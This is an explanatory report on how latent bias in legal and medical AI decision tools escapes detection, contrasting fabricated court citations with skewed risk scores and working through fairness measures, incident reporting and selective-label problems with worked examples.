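# Detecting latent bias in deployed AI decision systems in law and medicine

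## Overt failures and latent bias in legal and medical AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools now inform decisions about defendants, patients and litigants. Some produce a risk score, a number or category indicating how likely a person is to have an outcome such as a new arrest or a serious illness. Others read medical images, write clinical notes, or find and draft legal text. All of these tools make mistakes, some of which are much easier to notice than others.

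In November 2025, lawyers for the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, filed a brief that cited *Miller v. City of Greenville*, a supposed 1971 decision that does not exist. The judge could not find it and on 10 December ordered the lawyers to explain. According to the 2026 *Sanctions Order* from the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, the city's lawyer had copied the output of an AI research tool without checking it. The opposing lawyer had done much the same with a drafting tool and cited two fictitious cases.

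Suppose a hospital uses software to estimate each patient's risk of serious illness, and nurses monitor patients more closely if their score is 25% or above. The software scores every patient in one ethnic group five points too low, so a patient whose real risk is 27% is scored at 22% and misses the closer monitoring. The nurses have no reason to doubt the score, because 22% is an ordinary value. If the patient then falls ill, that doesn't show the score was wrong, because about one in five patients with a true risk of 22% fall ill.

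The invented decision is an overt failure because a competent person can recognise the error from that case alone. The low scores are a latent bias because they systematically disadvantage a group, and someone can detect this only by comparing cases.

People can miss an overt failure if they do not look for it, even when the check is easy and one case is enough to establish the failure. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, a lawyer searched for "Varghese", an appeal decision that ChatGPT had made up, failed to find it, and relied on it anyway. The colleague who signed the filing had read it for flow and grammar. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) records that the lawyers submitted the filing on 1 March and that the opposing side reported on 15 March that it could not locate most of the cases. The clerk of the appeals court later confirmed that "Varghese" was not authentic.

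Safety science used the word "latent" earlier. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguished active failures, the immediately harmful errors of pilots, train drivers and control-room staff, from latent failures, whose consequences "may lie dormant for a long time" until a local trigger exposes them. Reason compared latent failures to pathogens in a body and traced most of them to designers, managers and regulators, who work far from the scene. Similarly, the people who choose what a risk score should predict may do so years before a judge or nurse reads one. But Reason's latent failures ended in disasters that were then investigated, such as a ferry sinking or a station fire, whereas a biased score does harm from the first day and may never cause anything that looks like an accident. Reason also conceded that the pathogen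 comparison would be of little value if people could identify latent failures only in hindsight, and the same concern applies to latent bias.

### The tools, and who learns what happened

US courts consult recidivism scores, which estimate the chance that a person will reoffend, when they set bail, pass sentence or consider parole. *Efficiency vs. Equity* (Atkinson and Casagrande, 2026) reviews 56 studies of the tools that produce these scores. COMPAS, a commercial product, appears in 37 of the studies and the Public Safety Assessment in 19. Most of the tools are simple by current standards, typically a logistic regression that adds up weighted facts such as age and past convictions and converts the total into a probability. None of the studies reported a deep neural network scoring defendants in court.

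The judge sees the score and is usually free to use it as they see fit, but it is harder to learn whether the score was right. A released defendant may not be arrested again until years later, and the case may go to a different court. If the defendant is detained, nobody can find out what they would have done if released. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determined whose outcomes anyone could observe. Outside researchers have to gather the court records themselves, and Atkinson and Casagrande note that a tool is usually several years old before they can examine it. Of the 56 studies, 36 relied on a single set of COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida, which is now more than a decade old.

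Hospital risk models do a similar job with electronic health records. The Epic sepsis model, for example, warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) lists it as a case where the patients in real hospitals differed from those in the training data. Clinicians who get an alert can follow that patient and see whether the alert made sense, but they get no such prompt for patients the model didn't flag. Software that looks for melanoma in skin photographs or disease in X-rays has the same gap, and a cancer it missed may turn up much later at another clinic.

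Clinicians use language models to summarise records, write notes and help with triage (sorting patients by urgency), and lawyers use them for research and drafting. A user who asks about one person doesn't see how the model would have answered if that person had belonged to another group.

A legal brief is read by an opponent with every reason to attack it and a judge who has to rely on it. A defendant can dispute a risk score, but has only that one score to argue from. Hospitals have no built-in opponent. Runquist (2026) argues in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that they are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect inequity.

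### How a model absorbs bias from its data

To build a risk model, a developer collects past cases. Each case has features (such as age, blood pressure or previous convictions) and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict. A fitting procedure then adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Because the procedure uses only these records, a well-fitted model will reproduce any systematic errors in them.

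**Label bias** arises when the label departs from what the decision is really about, and does so more for one group. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, give the example of arrest standing in for crime. Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that 30% of released defendants reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods. Police catch half of the reoffenders in one, and 70% in the other, where they patrol more. Leaving wrongful arrests aside, the rearrest rates are

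0.30 × 0.50 = 15% and 0.30 × 0.70 = 21%.

A model that predicts rearrest perfectly will score people from the second neighbourhood 40% higher than people from the first, although both groups behave identically. An auditor who compares the scores with later arrests will find nothing wrong, because the audit uses the same faulty label.

Some results are absurd enough for someone to notice. Atkinson and Casagrande describe a tool, the Static Risk Assessment, that gave convicted murderers lower risk scores because police seldom rearrested them, as many were still in prison. A six-point gap between two neighbourhoods does not look absurd, so it can go unnoticed.

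**Proxies** are variables that stand in for others, as a postcode can for ethnicity. Atkinson and Casagrande's sources also mention income and the number of times police have stopped a person. Removing race from the data therefore does not remove the information about it. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) tried to predict race in 844 Black and 844 White intensive-care patients matched on age, gender, diagnosis and severity of illness. Using only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, their best model reached an AUC of 0.74, which means it would correctly rank a pair of patients, one from each group, about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026) reports that other models can identify race from chest X-rays. Researchers trained these models to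 identify race, and a model trained for another task may not use the same signal. Even so, a vendor's assurance that race is not an input is worth very little. A label can also be a proxy, as in the health-cost algorithm that predicted spending on patients and so understated how sick Black patients were.

**Faulty measurement** partly explains that 0.74. The most informative variable was oxygen saturation from a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through the finger. Models using oximeter readings reached 0.72, while those using oxygen measurements from a line in the artery reached 0.60. The clip tends to read too high on darker skin. Of 18 retrospective clinical studies in the 2024 systematic review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy*, 17 found some inaccuracy related to ethnicity. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* (2023) includes a study of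 26,603 intensive-care patients in which the device missed low oxygen in 3.6% of White patients and 6.2% of Black patients. A model that uses these readings without correction will rate some Black patients as healthier than they are.

A bad reading may not change what doctors do. Zhang, Jung and Mahajan (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, used causal methods to isolate the effect of the racial discrepancy in oximeter readings on decisions to put patients on invasive ventilation, and found it to be minimal. Their result covers one decision in intensive care, where staff have other measurements to go on, but it is a good reason not to assume that a biased instrument leads to biased outcomes.

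Missing records can cause errors, just as inaccurate measurements can. Cross and colleagues describe a hypothetical algorithm that ranks emergency patients for beds partly by their past diagnoses. If a patient's heart failure is recorded only at another hospital, the algorithm gives the patient a lower score, as if they had never had it. Poorer patients more often get their care from several institutions, so this error affects them more.

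**Under-represented groups** get less accurate results because the model has too few examples of them to learn from. Most melanoma-detection models learned from photographs of light skin, and Cross and colleagues report that they perform worse on lesions in darker skin. Sampling in proportion to the population does not necessarily help. Suresh and Guttag point out that a group making up 5% of the population will make up 5% of a proportional sample, which may still be too little. Good average accuracy can then hide poor accuracy for the smaller group.

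**Past human judgments copied as truth** are harder to repair than a shortage of data. Suresh and Guttag contrast two engineers. One finds that a smile detector misses too many women's smiles, and improves it by adding pictures of women. The other finds that a model for rating job candidates marks women down, but adding data on women changes nothing because the labels are ratings by people who marked women down. In medicine, a diagnosis often stands in for having the condition, and doctors more often miss or misdiagnose women's illnesses when a symptom is self-reported pain. The free text of medical records has the same problem. Velichkovska and colleagues cite a study in which Black patients were 2.5 times as likely as White patients to have a negative description in their notes, and *Artificial intelligence for symptom assessment and patient-reported outcomes in neuro-oncology* (2026) points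 out that developers train language models on clinicians' notes.

### Measuring the error

Suppose the imaginary hospital described earlier has 100 patients from each of two groups. The groups have the same real risks, and 20 patients in each fall ill, but the software scores everyone in group B five percentage points too low. It flags anyone who scores 25% or above.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
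| Average score | 20% | 15% |
| Flagged, fell ill | 14 | 11 |
| Flagged, stayed well | 16 | 8 |
| Not flagged, fell ill | 6 | 9 |
| Not flagged, stayed well | 64 | 72 |
| False negative rate | 6 of 20 = 30% | 9 of 20 = 45% |
| False positive rate | 16 of 80 = 20% | 8 of 80 = 10% |

A tool is calibrated when its predicted frequencies match the actual ones, so about 20% of people scored at 20% should have the outcome. The averages give a rough check of calibration. The software predicted 20 illnesses in group A and 20 occurred, but it predicted 15 in group B and 20 occurred. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses, and the false positive rate is the share of people without it whom the tool flags.

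Eleven people in group B had real risks between 25% and 30%, but the software scored them below the threshold. Three of them fell ill. Nobody on a busy ward would notice three extra missed patients in a hundred, and even a careful auditor could not rule out chance, which commonly moves a count of 20 up or down by about four. With 1,000 patients, the software would predict 150 illnesses and the hospital would see about 200, a gap far too large for chance to explain.

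Group B also has the lower false positive rate, which can help or hurt the group depending on what a flag does. Here a flag brings extra care, so group B loses out. If the same numbers came from a bail tool and a flag meant jail, group A would be worse off, because twice as many of its harmless members as group B's would be locked up. The two groups in this example have the outcome equally often. When groups have it at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy all three measures at once.

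### When a difference counts as bias

The lower scores for group B were wrong because the two groups fell ill equally often. Real groups often differ, and then a gap in scores may reflect a gap in illness that doctors need to know about. Suresh and Guttag note that diabetes complications vary between ethnic groups, as do levels of HbA1c, the blood marker doctors use to monitor the disease. A single formula that ignores these differences may suit no group well. In hiring, by contrast, the law can forbid an employer to consider ethnicity at all.

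So an auditor who has found a difference still has to argue that it is unjustified, and people start that argument from different assumptions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a dependence on a sensitive trait that "in principle" should not be there, which leaves open whose principle applies. It describes two worldviews. Under WYSIWYG ("what you see is what you get"), the records report people's qualities fairly, and differences between groups in the records are legitimate grounds for unequal results. Under WAE ("we're all equal"), the groups do not differ in the underlying quality, so a gap in the records can come from how people measured that quality.

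Part of this dispute is factual. With better evidence on how many offences police miss in each neighbourhood, we could judge how far to trust rearrest as a label. But people could still disagree if the records were perfect and a poor neighbourhood had more crime because of how past governments had treated it. Suresh and Guttag would call this historical bias, since an accurate score can go on harming the people who live there. Someone who thinks a court should act on the actual risk, whatever its origin, would call the score correct. People also disagree about which errors matter most. In Suresh and Guttag's example of predictive policing, the police may want few false negatives, to avoid missing dangerous people, while the communities they police may care more about false positives.

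## Which errors come to light: evidence from incident records

Records of AI mistakes in law and medicine contain many overt failures and hardly any latent bias, as we would expect if overt failures are easier to notice. But the records include only errors that someone noticed and reported, so the counts alone can't settle whether overt failures are easier to notice. Better evidence comes from how errors get into the record and what happens to similar errors where nobody has a reason to look.

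### Fabricated citations in court

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the case with the invented "Varghese" decision, was the first of its kind to become widely known. After the airline's lawyers reported the missing cases, Judge Castel could not find several of them either and ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to produce copies. By his account, the copy of "Varghese" starts with a claim over one person's death, turns into another passenger's complaint about an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. Its docket number belonged to an unrelated case. The plaintiff's lawyers did not start admitting what had happened until 25 May, and Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

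In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. At the end of that year it held about 712 decisions, roughly 90% of them written in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By late November 2026 it held 2,334, as Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). In October 2026, 1,492 of its 2,184 entries came from the United States, according to a count by Vaquill, a legal software vendor. Charlotin told Robert that American court information is easier to get, so the US share partly reflects this access.

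*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most entries involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) puts the split at about 60% to 40% for the United States alone. In the barrister Matthew Lee's separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), 64 of the 100 entries concern people without a lawyer, 18 concern lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Lee warns that some entries are only suspected uses of AI, and that the figures don't show which group makes more errors. Determining that would require knowing how many filings each group writes with AI.

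The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models. Heavier penalties may also have helped. heise's *AI hallucinations in court* reports that a federal court in Oregon made one lawyer pay more than $100,000. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise as Charlotin finds more older cases, so part of the decline may disappear. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and Robert's article, which counts only 117 cases for the fourth quarter up to then, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters.

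Invented cases are unusually easy to expose. Opposing lawyers have a reason to look for them, because a fake citation helps their side. Anyone can paste a citation into a free lookup tool run by the Free Law Project, a US nonprofit, and see within minutes whether the case exists. The judge can then fine the lawyer who cited it and publish the reasons, which is how the incident ends up in Charlotin's database.

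Other legal errors are harder to catch. Hicks lists citations to real cases that don't support the point, which take careful reading to detect, and citations to real cases that a later court has set aside, which take a citator (a database of how courts have treated each decision). A weak argument is the hardest to catch. Hicks cites tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client had no need to give up. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice such a concession, and the opponent, who would point out a fake citation, has every reason not to mention it.

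### Reports and recalls of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers, importers and hospitals to report certain problems with medical devices already in use. A manufacturer must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). The usual deadline is 30 days. Reporting is voluntary for clinicians and patients, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026). The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. A recall is a separate step, in which the manufacturer corrects a faulty device or takes it off the market.

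Babic and colleagues matched 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor with an app, accounted for 594 of the reports. These counts can't establish whether the two are the worst devices, because nobody knows how often people used each device, and the makers of these two may be more diligent about reporting. The reporters classed 91% of the events as malfunctions and two as deaths, although they didn't blame the device for either death. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73% left out whether the reporter was a health professional.

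In one of these reports, a patient had a clear result from a heart analysis product and later developed serious chest pain. A scan showed that the result had been a false negative, and the company traced it to an analyst's mistake. The system could catch this error because the patient had a definite result that a later test contradicted.

In another set of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, 16% described actual harm and 4% near misses. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reviews this evidence and points out that such reports rarely separate the AI's role from that of the hardware, the data transfer or the user.

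Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 43, or 4.8%. The median time from FDA authorisation to recall was 458 days, but a fault may have appeared long after authorisation, so this figure doesn't measure how long detection took. Manufacturers recalled 12% of the devices that combined software with hardware and 2% of those that were software alone. This may be because hardware breaks more often, but a broken part is also easier to see than a bad prediction.

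Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE or in the safety notices published by regulators in 18 European countries. The researchers matched records by manufacturer and device name, so they may have missed some matches. Even so, the reports seem to be an incomplete record of faults serious enough for a recall. Recall figures are incomplete too. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes an earlier recall study that had to exclude software updates not labelled as recalls. A vendor could correct a biased model in such an update, and the correction would not appear in the recall figures.

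Incident reports also describe one patient at a time, which makes latent bias harder to detect than missing data does. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom have it. The device clearly overestimates the risk across the group, but no report about a single patient would show this.

The same problem occurs in the imaginary hospital from the previous section. Nine patients in group B fell ill without being flagged, and the bias accounts for three of them. Nothing in the nine charts shows which three, so a nurse who wanted to report the bias could not identify an incident it had caused.

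The problem codes that Ren and colleagues analysed include temperature, contamination, labelling, software and output, but there is no code for a difference between groups of patients. A hospital could report a skewed score under "output", but it would first have to compare the groups itself, and in surveys many hospitals report no such check. When a tool misses a patient altogether, there may be no output to report. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, points out that a system logs nothing when it produces no output, so the missed diagnosis is recorded as the clinician's omission.

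This may change, because in November 2026 the head of ECRI, a US nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to help develop a way of measuring how AI devices perform over time in hospitals. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI, and the first have come in. If the network collects single incidents, it will miss a skew between patient groups, as MAUDE does. Measuring performance over time could reveal such a skew if hospitals record which group each patient belongs to.

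### Four conditions for an error to come to light

The contrast between courts and hospitals suggests a simple argument. An incident report can reveal an error only if all of these hold:

1. The error is visible in a case that someone sees.
2. That person can recognise it as an error.
3. They have a motive to report it.
4. There is a channel for the report, leading to someone who can act.

A fake citation in a contested lawsuit meets all four conditions. Latent bias fails the first, because by definition no single case shows it. How long the bias lasts is an empirical question that depends on whether anyone compares cases.

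Without that comparison, the other conditions tend to fail as well. Even a skilled nurse sees nothing that looks wrong. Patients who lose out don't know it, so they don't complain. A hospital or vendor that looks for bias may find an expensive problem that nobody was asking about. Even users who know that a tool is poor may not report it. Babic and colleagues imagine doctors in a triage unit who find a product useless and ignore it, because nobody thinks of uselessness as a reportable event. In the Netherlands, a probation tool ran for years with errors that nobody noticed until inspectors examined it.

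Fake references in scientific papers offer a test of how much motive matters, because they are almost the same error as fake citations in court. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone pointed to works that do not exist. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Looking up a reference is about as easy as looking up a court decision, but a scientific paper has no opposing side that gains from exposing a fake. Overt errors can therefore get through in huge numbers even when they are trivial to check.

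Yin's data also contain a latent bias. The invented references disproportionately credited men and already prominent scholars. An editor who caught one would learn that the work did not exist, but could not detect the skew, which appears only across many references.

The four conditions apply to incident reports but not to every way of finding an error. An auditor with thousands of scores and outcomes can look for bias without waiting for an injured patient or an angry opponent. Latent bias may therefore still be detectable, but a hospital or court that relies on incident reports should not expect to learn of it.

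### The errors that nobody caught

Charlotin's database can't show that courts notice fake citations quickly, because it includes only decisions in which a court dealt with invented material. Charlotin states that the universe of fake citations is "necessarily wider", and UNC Law Library notes that readers see only the instances when someone got caught and the court reported it. The opposing lawyers in *Mata* took two weeks to catch the error, but an average of such detection times would leave out the fake citations that nobody caught.

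Even the caught cases are hard to count. In early June 2026, when Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had put warnings on 889 and 797 decisions, respectively. Professionals can also miss an invented case that has a warning printed on it. When the judge in *Mata* attached "Varghese" to the sanctions order, with a watermark warning against citing it, both services at first loaded the full text into their databases and added links to the other fake cases it cited, then removed it within days.

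Measuring how many fake citations courts miss would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings, much as Yin did for science. The Free Law Project already has software that can check a whole brief at once against more than 18 million citations.

Medicine has at least one check of this kind. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, where reviewers examined 1,469 patient visits in which clinicians had used a language model. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations had reached the final notes, even though the errors were overt enough for reviewers to recognise from a single visit. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and reported no serious adverse events attributed to the tool, so an incident system in those clinics might have recorded nothing.

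Overt failures are therefore not always noticed quickly, though people can notice them quickly if they have a reason to look. Latent bias can't be noticed in a single case even by someone looking for it. A lack of reported bias also doesn't show that a system is unbiased. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026), a review of radiology products, finds little evidence either proving or disproving bias against patient subgroups in commercial medical AI.

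### Are algorithms easier to check than people?

In a 2019 *New York Times* essay, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan argued almost the opposite of the pessimistic view. To study discrimination by employers, he and Marianne Bertrand had sent out thousands of fictitious résumés under typically White or Black names and counted the replies. He and other colleagues found the bias in the health-cost algorithm by comparing its scores with existing medical records. An employer may not know why one résumé appealed more than another, and investigators can't have the same employer judge a résumé afresh under a different name, whereas they can run the same case through a program as often as they like.

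*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, makes the legal version of the argument. Whoever builds an algorithm has to choose what it predicts and which data it learns from, and investigators can examine those choices in a way they can't examine a person's hunch. The paper adds that this depends on the law requiring organisations to keep the data and records of those choices, and to let investigators see them.

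An investigator who can run the deployed version on invented cases can test whether changing a patient's recorded race changes the score. This test would not have revealed the bias in the health-cost algorithm, which did not use race as an input. To find that bias, the researchers needed the scores of many real patients, their race, and a measure of illness other than cost. To explain it, they had to know that the algorithm predicted cost.

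Often the vendor has the model but may never learn what happened to the patients, while the hospital has the patients' records but may not have the formula. A defendant has only a single score. With full access, a program is easier to check than a person, as Mullainathan argues. Finding a bias in it also reveals more, because one program may score patients in hundreds of hospitals, while a study of a biased judge covers only that judge. Without access, a program can be harder to check than a person, since a lawyer can at least question a witness. Researchers could not query COMPAS at will, which helps explain why so many relied on the same records from one Florida county.

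## What a bias audit can prove in theory

An auditor who has the score, group and later outcome of thousands of people can compare the groups directly and will nearly always find a difference. Deciding whether the difference amounts to bias is harder, and for some kinds of bias no number of records is enough.

### Why the fairness measures conflict

In the dispute over COMPAS, critics compared error rates, while defenders compared how often flagged defendants went on to reoffend, and the two measures pointed in opposite directions on the same records. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could have their numbers right. The argument needs four quantities, each measured within one group:

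- p, the base rate: the share of the group who have the outcome, here reoffending.
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged people who have the outcome.
- FNR and FPR, the false negative and false positive rates from the hospital example.

In a group of N people, N × p reoffend, and the tool flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms. Dividing the false alarms by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives

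FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Now take two groups of 1,000 defendants and a tool with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend, flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Do not reoffend, flagged | 233 | 140 |
| False positive rate | 233 of 500 = 47% | 140 of 700 = 20% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the 50% group as in the other. That group has more reoffenders, so the tool makes more correct flags there. Because the same share of flags is wrong in both groups, it also makes more false alarms, and these fall on a smaller number of people who would not reoffend.

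The PPV and both error rates can't all be equal across the two groups, so Chouldechova sets out three options. A developer can accept the unequal false positive rates. The developer can instead lower the 47% rate to 20% and keep the PPV at 60%, but the tool must then miss 70% of the reoffenders in the 50% group. Or the developer can equalise both error rates and let the PPV differ, which Chouldechova thinks may be the best choice in some cases. With an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 30% in both groups, 78% of flagged people in the 50% group would reoffend, against 60% in the other, so a judge should take a flag less seriously when the defendant comes from the 30% group.

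The gap affects defendants even if nobody made a mistake. If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, harmless defendants serve an average of 5.6 extra months in the 50% group and 2.4 in the 30% group.

The conflict remains even when the scores aren't divided into "high" and "low". *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three requirements for the scores themselves: calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. It proves that a tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

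Suppose that 50% of people reoffend in one group of 1,000 and 30% in another. Calibrated scores add up to the number of people who reoffend, so they total 500 in the first group and 300 in the second. Suppose also that reoffenders score 0.6 on average in both groups. In the first group, their scores total 300, which leaves 200 for the 500 people who do not reoffend, an average of 0.40. In the second, reoffenders' scores total 180, which leaves 120 for the 700 who do not reoffend, an average of 0.17. As long as reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, the averages for people who do not reoffend can match only if every reoffender scores 1.0 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

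Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that approximate fairness doesn't avoid the problem, because a tool that nearly meets all three conditions must either predict almost perfectly or be used on groups with nearly equal base rates. The result holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge's private estimates.

When the base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions by giving everybody the average score, but it would be useless. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), a study of models that predict deaths in hospital, tested a method that reweights the training data to balance patient groups, and got a similar result. Anyone who checked only false positives would have recommended the method, because it pushed false positive rates close to zero across ethnicity, gender and insurance type. But the model then caught only about 15% to 45% of deaths in the various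 ethnic groups, compared with roughly 70% to 96% for the original model and the other methods.

### What an unequal error rate shows

Unequal error rates between groups do not alone prove that a model is faulty. If base rates differ between groups and the model's flags are equally reliable for each group, an imperfect model must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

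*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) extends the point to the best model anyone could build from the available data. It analyses six simple ways in which groups can differ. The best model was guaranteed to have equal error rates in only one of them, and only if it ignored group membership. In that case, sick people look alike in every group and only the number of sick people varies. The best model that uses group membership was calibrated for each group in all six.

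Calibration is therefore the more informative check. If people in one group fall ill more often than their scores predict, a better model for that group exists. Passing the check shows less, because a crude model can also be calibrated. A tool that gave everyone in a neighbourhood the neighbourhood's average risk would predict the correct frequencies, but it would still penalise careful people for living near careless ones.

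Different base rates don't excuse every gap in false positive rates. The formula is an identity, so if the gap is larger than the base rates explain, the PPV or the FNR must also differ, and an auditor can check both. Base rates can't explain any gap at the imaginary hospital from earlier, which scored group B five points too low, because its two groups fell ill equally often. An auditor would still want to rule out another innocent explanation there, which is that a symptom may signal illness clearly in one group and poorly in the other. Errors would then be more common in the second group even if the scoring formula used the data as well as possible, and the remedy would be better data.

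Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the comparison so that the groups resemble each other in relevant features. This helps only if the auditor chooses those features well. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, where a lender turns down whole neighbourhoods to turn down the people who live there. An analyst who compares only applicants from the same neighbourhood will find no discrimination, because the lender used neighbourhood to discriminate.

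### Auditing against a biased label

All of these checks compare scores with recorded outcomes, so a model will pass if those records have the same bias as its training data. In the two neighbourhoods described earlier, people reoffended at the same rate, but uneven policing produced rearrest rates of 15% and 21%.

A fair model would do worse in such an audit than the biased one. Suppose a developer corrected for the difference in policing and scored both neighbourhoods at their real reoffending rate of 30%. Compared with arrest rates, the scores would be 15 points too high in the lightly policed neighbourhood and 9 points too high in the other, so the auditor would fail the model for both inaccuracy and bias.

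Collecting more arrest records won't show whether a gap in rearrest rates comes from differences in offending or in policing. Rearrest rates of 15% and 21% could arise if two groups reoffend at the same rate but are policed differently. They could also arise if police catch half of the reoffenders in both groups and the true reoffending rates are 30% and 42%. Both explanations produce the same data, so no statistical test can distinguish them. Pfohl and colleagues make the general point that detecting errors of this kind in observed data requires some knowledge of how the bias arose.

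Chouldechova's analysis relied on rearrests, which miss many crimes. She cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, and warns that a fairness audit's findings could be misleading if some groups are more likely to be caught than others.

The auditor needs a second measure of the outcome that doesn't share the first one's flaw, such as a survey of crime victims to compare with arrests, or the measure of illness that revealed the health-cost algorithm's bias.

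### People whose outcomes nobody sees

Selective labels, such as the missing outcomes of detained defendants, can mislead an auditor even when the record is accurate. Suppose a tool assigns a 40% risk of rearrest to each of 200 defendants, 100 from the east of a city and 100 from the west. Judges then decide whom to release.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 60 | 90 |
| Released and rearrested | 15 (25%) | 27 (30%) |
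| Detained | 40 | 10 |
| Lowest possible rate for all 100 | 15% | 27% |
| Highest possible rate for all 100 | 55% | 37% |

Going by the released defendants, the tool overstates the risk in both places, and by more in the east. But the judges may have kept the most dangerous defendants in jail. If 25 of the 40 detained in the east would have been rearrested, the true rate there was exactly 40% and the tool was right. In the west, even if all ten detained defendants would have been rearrested, the rate would reach only 37%. So the west is the only place where the records show an overstatement, and the simple comparison picked out the wrong side of the city. (With only 100 people on each side, 37% against 40% could also be chance. Assume much larger numbers in the same proportions.)

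The last two rows of the table are bounds, the range that remains when the auditor assumes nothing about the missing people. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a single answer only by adding assumptions, including that release was as good as random among people with the same recorded facts and that everyone had some chance of release. There is reason to doubt the first assumption because, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out, judges probably act on things that never enter the records, and an evaluation that ignores this can mislead. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also notes that a judge may set bail, which the defendant then pays or doesn't, so a person's outcome can go unseen because they were poor.

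An auditor can do better where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. If a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants and a strict one 60%, and both see the same mix of people, the lenient judge's records show what happened to many of the people whom the strict judge would have jailed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a method called contraction that uses this difference. The analyst starts with the people the lenient judge released, removes those with the highest risk scores until only 60% of the original defendants remain, and compares their rearrests with those of the strict judge's 60%, using only observed outcomes. The method can't show what would have happened if the 10% whom even the lenient judge detained had been released, and it fails if the judges see different kinds of cases.

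Some defendants are ineligible for bail, so even the most lenient judge cannot release them, and nobody observes what they would have done if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes to fill such gaps with the experts' judgment where they consistently agree. That may be sensible for building a predictor, but it is risky in a bias audit, because a prejudice that all the judges share would be recorded as fact.

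Treatment causes a related problem in medicine because it changes the outcome. If a tool flags a patient and doctors then treat them successfully, the patient looks like a false positive. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) mentions this problem in SCORE2, a European tool that estimates the ten-year risk of a first cardiovascular event. Its developers didn't account for preventive treatment that patients began during follow-up. If doctors act on flags more often for one group, that group's false positive rate will look worse because treatment prevented more of the predicted outcomes.

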